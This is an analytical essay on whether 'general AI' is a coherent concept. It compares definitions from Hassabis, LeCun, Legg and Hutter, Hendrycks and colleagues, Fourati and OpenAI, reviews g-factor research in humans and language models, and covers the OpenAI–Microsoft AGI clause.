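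Hassabis based his main argument on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. Hassabis accepted that any real, finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he thought a general architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models, such as LLMs, that people adapt to many uses) as approximate Turing machines.

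This proves less than he needs, because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. Given enough memory, it could run a program for any computable task, but somebody would have to supply the program. A general intelligence has to find the right program itself, from a reasonable amount of experience, and universality alone does not guarantee that it can.

In a different reply, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal. They argue that even if brains were universal, people could handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, because their memory, time and attention are finite. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

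The fraction is tiny, but only if one counts all functions equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Nearly all of those functions are patternless lists that no finite system could learn. By this measure, a human, a wasp and a thermostat would all count as specialised, so the word would no longer distinguish them. The reply works against the claim that people are universal, which Hassabis had explicitly separated from his own.

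The argument from finite resources has a similar flaw. Goldfeder and colleagues present it as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem isn't about resources. They worry about spreading finite energy too thinly, which assumes that every task needs its own share. But a student who learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, physics and cooking. They also classify universal intelligence as infeasible on these grounds, although its weights shrink so fast as environments get more complex that the simpler ones make up most of the total. Leike and Hutter show that a finite agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, in a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, by following a stored table of what AIXI would do for a large enough number of initial steps. The table would be impractically large and nobody knows how to compute its entries, but the result shows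 that finite resources alone don't rule out a very high score.

### Speed of learning as the measure

Legg and Hutter accept that a giant lookup table could have high universal intelligence, though this strikes many people as a cheat. They say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table, as long as it succeeds at a wide range of tasks. They respond similarly to Searle's Chinese room, since understanding matters to them only if it measurably affects performance.

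In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that excludes the lookup table. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are whatever the designers built in, experience is the practice the system has had, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If one program reaches a given standard at an unfamiliar game after 50 rounds and another needs 50 million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided both started with equal knowledge. The lookup table scores badly because its builders put in all the answers beforehand. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test for this efficiency.

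In 2026, LeCun similarly argued that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. He cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, quoted in The Decoder: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI, also puts learning first. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all of them, the important ones, those humans can do, or the important ones among those. SAI only requires a system to be able to learn the important tasks, whether or not humans can do them. They consider this easier to assess than a definition based on performance, because one can time how fast a system adapts, whereas a list of everything it should be able to do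 never ends. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they want people to judge progress by "how quickly and reliably" systems produce new competence.

LeCun and his co-authors overstate the contrast with Legg and Hutter, whom they fault for valuing ability over adaptability. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, and unless it relies on a lookup table, it can earn a high score only by learning. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. SAI is also close to what Hassabis was defending, since both describe a system that would specialise in practice. They disagree about whether it should be able to learn anything computable, as Hassabis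 wants, or anything important, as LeCun and his co-authors want, but much of the argument in December 2025 was about the word "general".

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Timing a learner does not remove the need to choose tasks. A system may pick up board games in minutes and take months to learn to fold laundry, and its average speed depends on how many of each the tester includes. Majumdar builds this dependence into his definition. In his account, the statement that a system has AGI is incomplete until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. His measure of generality is

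$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $B$ is its budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and tools, and $\tau$ is a task. $\Pi$ is the agent's score on the task within that budget. $\mu$ is the distribution of tasks (in Legg and Hutter's formula it stood for an environment), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks drawn from that distribution. Legg and Hutter's measure has nearly the same form, but they fix the distribution by complexity and set no budget.

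Majumdar also defines a stricter version, the score that an agent reaches on all but a small share of tasks. This fits the ordinary idea of generality better than an average does. In the example with three environments, suppose tasks come up in proportion to the weights and an agent may fail on one task in ten. The generalist's strict score is then 0.6, and the specialist's is 0 because the specialist fails on 5 tasks out of 13. Swapping the complexities of A and B changes neither score, although it reversed the ranking by averages. A stricter measure still depends on the choice of tasks, but it can stop small changes in the weights from deciding which agent counts as more general.

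Majumdar is harsher, arguing that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If someone replaces one task in a hundred, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall by at most 0.01, so a system loses its status only if it had barely qualified. The score can fall further when every task changes slightly, for example in its wording, because a system may handle one phrasing and fail at another.

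Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that a machine therefore cannot certify its own. The same limit applies to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they ever crash, yet engineers still prove some programs safe and test others on sample inputs. He concludes that schemes for self-improvement are ill-posed if they depend on a machine certifying its own general intelligence. But a machine could improve itself by trial and error without such a certificate, as human engineers improve machines now.

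His central point also applies to SAI, because "anything important" still requires choosing which tasks count. A hospital and an army would list different tasks, and a system could adapt quickly to every task on one list while learning very little on the other.

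## General intelligence as human-level ability

By one definition, a machine has general intelligence if it can do whatever people can do. This standard is far less demanding than universal intelligence, and humans are an existing example of it. But people differ greatly in their abilities, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether "general intelligence" is a real ability or only a pattern in test scores.

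### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, note that researchers have since found it in many cultures, and in orangutans, dogs and deer. They put the average correlation between two mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

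Spearman argued that every test partly measures one general ability, which he called g. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying variables. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it usually yields a general factor that accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores. This factor also helps predict school results, job performance and health. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that separately designed sets of tests produce nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

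This evidence supports g as a summary of people's scores, but it doesn't show that anything in the brain causes the scores to rise and fall together. A price index similarly summarises thousands of prices without setting them.

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, proposed in 1916 that the mind consists of many small elements and each test draws on a sample of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* calls these elements bonds. Suppose there are 100 bonds whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25 bonds, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, roughly the figure for real tests. Factor analysis would find a general factor in these scores even though no bond is a general ability.

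*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* summarises several objections to the bonds theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended g. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, though one would expect them to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are clearly related tasks, yet they often correlate only modestly. The paper also criticises g theory, because a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is or how it works in the brain.

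Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a third explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which helps her learn to reason, and better reasoning helps her work out new words. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started out better at either ability gained more in the other. Mutualism predicts this, and it fitted the data better than g theory did. But the study covered only two abilities over a short period, so it cannot show that mutualism produced the whole positive manifold.

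Serpico and Frixione (2018) conclude in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* that AI researchers cannot safely rely on g. If human intelligence emerges from many interacting processes, an engineer who looks for a single general-purpose mechanism may be trying to copy something people don't have. This warning about design leaves open whether a machine could match the breadth of human ability. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, a machine could do so with many specialised parts.

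The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them bad at planning. Her example counts against the idea that one could improve every ability at once by increasing a single general capacity, but not against the positive manifold, which is based on comparisons between people. A six-year-old can learn faster than her father and plan worse, and still be better than most other six-year-olds at both.

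### A common factor in the scores of language models

Psychologists find g by comparing many people on many tests, and one can do the same with LLMs using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks developers use to compare models. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

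A general factor describes how scores vary together, so finding one does not mean that the models were close to human-level ability. It can appear among weak test-takers as easily as among strong ones. On one test of school mathematics, these models answered an average of only 18% of the questions correctly. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists use "AGI" for a level of intelligence, whereas general intelligence in people appears at every level. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

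The general factor may be so strong partly because the tests were similar. All 12 used text, and several were exams in school or college subjects. Model size probably contributes too, since models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) tended to score higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54. If larger models do better on every test, scores will rise together whether or not the models have a single general ability.

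The number of factors also changes with the tests and the models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The average correlation across their 29 models was lower, at 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted its data, though that factor did not fully explain how some pairs of tests were related.

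Krakauer found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Part of this is progress, since later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high.

Krakauer also divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. He concludes that AI is becoming more varied rather than converging on one general ability, but concedes that the four models in the last group are too few to confirm the change statistically.

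His other evidence for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the common factor from the scores on five benchmarks, he found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, as if models stronger in one area were weaker in others. But the subtraction alone produces nearly this result. When five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so the correlations between them must average about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and writing code, are more informative.

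Even a strong common factor among models would not show that they think as people do. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 LLMs on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes unnecessarily. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score with images rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. On text-only tests, the best models matched or beat the human participants.

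### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper bases its test for machines on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers: general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analyses, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

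Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they based the ten on a standard list of 16 broad abilities, leaving out six physical or sensory ones.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
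| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them, such as an address from earlier that day | 0% | 0% |
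| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, following a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". It was normal for an AI system in 2025, but an educated adult who knew calculus and forgot every conversation by the next day would need medical care. The scores cover models from 2023 and 2025, not newer systems. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

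The definition specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers and lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time. However, two graders may give the same system different scores.

The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to 44%. The ten abilities may not be the right ones for a machine either, since psychologists derived them from differences among people. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of the theory's broad abilities in LLM scores and found only a general factor and one group that combined reading with knowledge, though they considered some of their tests poor measures of reasoning.

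The most contestable decision Hendrycks and colleagues make is to treat tools and workarounds as "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. An LLM can make up for its lack of memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, and it can avoid inventing facts by searching the web. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. This is a good practical objection to present workarounds, but engineers could make rereading more efficient and reliable. The remaining objection is about where a memory has to be stored. People also keep diaries and look things up, and nobody thinks a historian lacks general intelligence because she uses a card index, although she also remembers much of what she wrote on the cards.

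### What averaging hides

An average can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth averages 90%, the same as one that scores 90% on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn of this, using memory storage as the ability at zero, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

The geometric mean separates the two systems. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, while the even system keeps its 90%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the arithmetic and geometric means as two settings of one formula:

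$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of abilities, $s_i$ is the score on each, and $p$ controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more weight. For a system with two abilities, at 100% and 25%, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%. Fourati's summary measure is the average result over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

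He applied it to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p$ = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to the geometric mean ($p$ = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p$ = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p$ = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's summary measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero on storing memories. Fourati reports 16% because he replaced each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula would still work. With a number a million times smaller, the result would be about 4%. This arbitrary choice of number affects the summary measure less, because most of that measure comes from values of $p$ well above 0. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get a little under 40% on the summary measure.

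Fourati's method rewards improving a system's weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. This fits the view that a mind can be only as good as its weakest essential ability, but someone has to decide which abilities are essential. A professor who has been deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, though she plainly has general intelligence. Even her arithmetic mean would be at most 90%.

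As further support for GPT-5's score of 24%, Fourati notes that two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles. These results are closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how difficult the designers made it, and an easier set of puzzles would have given results closer to the arithmetic mean.

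### Levels of performance and the value of work

Another approach is to judge a system only by what it can do, regardless of how the mind is structured. In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 preprint, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six grades: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They also separated narrow systems from general ones, so a chess program could be superhuman and still narrow. According to Scientific American, they placed ChatGPT and Gemini among the "emerging" general systems, which perform at least as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

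Grades suit a technology that improves gradually, and they let people discuss progress without agreeing on a single threshold. But Scientific American reports that the preprint does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to determine the human skill level for comparison. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to people's livelihoods, but whether a system qualifies depends on how one counts "most". In a town whose only workers are nine cleaners earning $20,000 a year each and a banker earning $300,000, a machine that could replace only the banker would do most of the work by value but only a tenth of the jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI,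 has moved away from a sharp threshold, saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

These definitions also compare AI with different groups of people. Hendrycks and colleagues name the well-educated adult, but they explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on their list. That is well beyond what a degree requires, since few graduates remember their calculus and can also keep a beat and judge musical notes. DeepMind's lowest grade above "no AI" uses an unskilled person, and the higher grades depend on how a system ranks among people. A machine might diagnose illness better than 99% of all adults but worse than most doctors, so its grade depends on who is in the comparison. OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" presumably refers to the people who do the work now, so the standard would be much higher in surgery than in data entry.

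The definitions differ just as much in the tasks they cover. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. They say their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". OpenAI's definition covers any paid work, including plumbing and nursing, but not unpaid care at home.

OpenAI's definition is stricter about help from others, since "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs constant direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

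Neither definition sets a limit on cost. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, but a system could get full marks while using a power station's entire output. OpenAI's definition could likewise cover a machine that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but costs a million dollars per contract, and such a machine would pose little threat to lawyers' jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

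### A worker that cannot remember

A hypothetical system runs law offices, call centres and building sites, directing robots where the work is physical. It works unsupervised and outperforms people at jobs that account for 70% of all wages. It sees, hears and reasons as well as any educated adult, but it has learned nothing since its training ended. Before each task, another program gives it notes on everything relevant that has happened so far.

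This system meets OpenAI's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for storing memories because they treat the notes as a workaround. Even if it were perfect at everything else, it would score 90% overall, so they would not count it as AGI, even though it had taken over most paid work. A defender of the systems reply to Searle could count the notes as part of the system, like the rulebook in the Chinese room. The system would then store memories and could meet both definitions.

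## Whether a disputed definition makes the concept incoherent

The same machine can meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, or the reverse. Sceptics often take such disagreement as evidence that "general AI" is an incoherent concept. They may mean that it contradicts itself, that it is vague, that people with different values will always dispute it, or that nobody has a valid way to measure it. Of these, only a contradiction would prove that general AI cannot exist.

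### Four defects a concept can have

A concept is contradictory if one can prove from its definition alone that nothing could satisfy it. A round square is contradictory because every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre, while a square's corners are farther from its centre than the middles of its sides are. "A program that can do every precisely stated task" is also contradictory, because no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

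Defining artificial general intelligence by human abilities avoids contradiction, because humans already have those abilities. Someone might still argue that no machine could have them, but they would need facts about machines or minds as well as a definition.

A concept is vague if some cases stay unsettled even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap and one grain does not, yet no single grain seems to make the difference. Philosophers still argue about how to resolve this paradox, but few conclude that heaps do not exist. AGI is vague too, because phrases like "most economically valuable work" and "well-educated adult" have no exact boundaries. There may be no fact about whether a borderline machine is AGI, but a chess computer clearly is not.

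The term "AGI" is vague in more ways than the term "heap". Piles of sand differ mainly in their number of grains, so people can agree on which of two piles is closer to being a heap. AI systems differ in breadth, skill, independence, cost and ability to learn. If one system is ahead of another in some of these respects and behind in others, people may disagree about which is closer to AGI.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concept" for a concept that people keep disputing because they value different parts of it. Democracy was one of his examples. Some people judge a democracy mainly by whether a majority can remove the government, others by whether all citizens have an equal chance of leading it, and others by how actively citizens take part. Learning more about a country will not settle which of these matters most. One way to distinguish a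 contested concept from a vague one is by how confident people are. A single person hesitates over whether a small pile is a heap, while two people can disagree about whether a country is a democracy even though each is quite sure.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI has several of the features Gallie attributed to essentially contested concepts. Calling something intelligent is partly praise, intelligence has many components, new cases can change how people understand it, and the rival parties know they disagree. Gallie also required the parties to recognise a shared exemplar of the concept, and the paper leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general.

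The last defect is the lack of a valid measure, meaning one whose results depend on the property it is supposed to measure. A written exam about recipes is a poor measure of cooking ability, because a candidate could memorise the answers and still cook badly. The exam's flaw does not make the concept of cooking incoherent. Similarly, people could tell hot from cold long before thermometers existed.

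### What the critics have shown

The most detailed case against the concept is *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues. It describes six "traps" that prevent researchers from choosing good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
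| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | Media reports that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers who credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice between values as purely technical | Universal intelligence |
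| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt | The pursuit of top benchmark scores |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about it | Papers that treat "generality" as central without defining it |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say | A profit threshold for AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft |

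The paper shows convincingly that AGI has no agreed meaning. It lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. It also gives good reasons to doubt some of the measures, since a model can do well on a test of "language understanding" even if no one has established that the test measures understanding. But none of the six traps amounts to a contradiction, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think that contested concepts are necessarily bad. They mention that other scholars have argued that disagreement about the concept of privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change.

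Their evidence that AGI makes the traps worse is weaker. They use examples and earlier scholarship to describe benchmark-chasing and exclusion throughout AI research, but they do not compare projects that aim at AGI with projects that don't. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the trouble would disappear if researchers stopped using the term.

They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and methods, and a larger role for other disciplines and the public in choosing them. They also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better, and admit they cannot rule it out. They object mainly that people want AGI as a goal precisely because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term encourages hype "no matter how well or poorly defined". If that is right, even a perfect definition would leave the hype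 in place, so the lack of one is not the main problem.

If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". What benefits human beings is at least as disputed as what intelligence is. The paper proposes working towards a legitimate agreement through democratic deliberation, but a defender of AGI could propose the same for AGI. The paper also allows that an emergency such as the climate crisis may require everyone to agree on one goal. Believers who fear extinction think AGI is such an emergency, so the disagreement is partly about the priority claim.

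Melanie Mitchell traces the dispute to different views of intelligence. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, a 2024 article in *Science*, she writes that many AI researchers tend to think of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals that engineers could keep increasing in a machine, while scientists who study human and animal minds tend to think it depends on a creature's body, surroundings and culture. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite her to support their complaint that people who claim to be replicating human intelligence ignore these debates.

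Mitchell expects long-term scientific research to settle what AGI means, a more optimistic view than Gallie's account would suggest. If psychologists found, for example, that people cannot develop ordinary reasoning without physical experience, a definition that left out physical skills would be harder to defend as a description of human intelligence. Such evidence could narrow the dispute, but it would not show whether reasoning or paid work matters more.

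### Settling the definition before the verdict

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in Mexico and the author of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for living with the disagreement. Before people argue about whether a system is AGI, they should settle which definition applies and who has the authority to apply and revise it. The procedure grades each definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

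- Can competent people turn the definition into a test that a system could fail?
- Does it require breadth across fields that someone fixed in advance?
- Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it name the standard of comparison, such as an average adult or an expert?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not combine the grades into a total, because a total would hide the differences the procedure is meant to reveal.

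Aguilera Briones applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance on a chosen set of tasks supported the claim. Definitions based on DeepMind's levels, psychologists' lists of abilities and the efficiency of learning did not. The economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones concludes that the definitions measure different quantities and are not rival estimates of the same one.

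Two definitions of artificial general intelligence can classify the same system differently and still measure the same quantity, because they may set different thresholds on one scale. Similarly, a man who is 180 centimetres tall is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. But the definitions can also rank systems in different orders, which suggests that they measure different quantities. A giant lookup table would score higher than a quick learner on performance but lower on efficiency of learning.

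"General AI" on its own therefore does not refer to one definite property, and to that extent the sceptics are right that the concept is incoherent. But anyone who specifies a definition can still make claims that are true or false, except in borderline cases. Aguilera Briones also requires a settled definition only for claims and rules that depend on the label. Researchers can study whether a system behaves dangerously without deciding whether to call it AGI. The gradings are provisional because one person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the trial.

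### Clear cases and a disputed boundary

Believers can point out that vague concepts have clear cases. A spam filter is not AGI. A machine that could learn any human job as quickly as a person, and then do it better, more cheaply and without supervision, would satisfy almost any definition that uses people as the standard. Someone can reasonably predict or fear such a machine without knowing exactly where AGI begins.

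In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the dispute to driving towards the San Francisco Bay Area, where people disagree more about the boundary as they get closer to it. A driver leaving Los Angeles does not need to know whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area, but a driver who has stopped in Santa Cruz and promised to call on arrival does. If AI is like this, people should expect more arguments about the definition of AGI as systems get closer to it, and those arguments do not show that AGI is imaginary.

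Disputes over the definition of AGI do not show that AGI is close, because people also argue more about a word when it becomes fashionable or when money depends on it. The comparison to a car driving from Los Angeles to San Francisco is also too simple in one respect, because a car is in only one place at a time. GPT-5, with its uneven scores, was more like a group of travellers, some already in San Francisco and others still in Los Angeles.

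Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar image to argue for abandoning the term. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when all AI was narrow, people could usefully point towards the whole cloud. The best systems are now inside it, meeting some definitions but falling well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because it has improved so unevenly, it could meet some definitions long before others.

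Toner thinks that people who expect a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones also have vague boundaries, but they separate dangers that the term "AGI" groups together. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses even if it still relied on humans for electricity. She keeps "superintelligence" as a rough direction because it is far enough from existing systems that the details don't matter yet.

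### How much precision a use requires

Definitions help people identify important concepts, as Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*, and what is important depends on what someone wants to do. A reviewer can manage with a loose definition. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judges a new Claude model to be "almost" there. Readers know which standard the reviewer used, and little depends on the verdict. By contrast, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman specified no definition, test or threshold when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, so a listener who disagreed would not have known what to dispute.

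Forecasters need more precise wording, because milestones that sound almost the same can get very different dates. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Experts gave the full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later.

Warnings can be vaguer, as with the plague precautions at Ragusa, if false alarms do little harm. Governments planning for changes in employment may have little use for any definition of AGI. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone for AI that transforms society. They argue that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period, not on a sudden breakthrough. A government that accepts this would learn more from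 counting the employers that use AI than from the date on which someone announces AGI.

Contracts need much greater precision because the parties may benefit from conflicting interpretations, as OpenAI and Microsoft learned over seven years.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), has almost the same wording as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

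The definition did not specify how to count "most" work, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into the company, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI could therefore interpret a vague phrase in a way that would take away Microsoft's rights.

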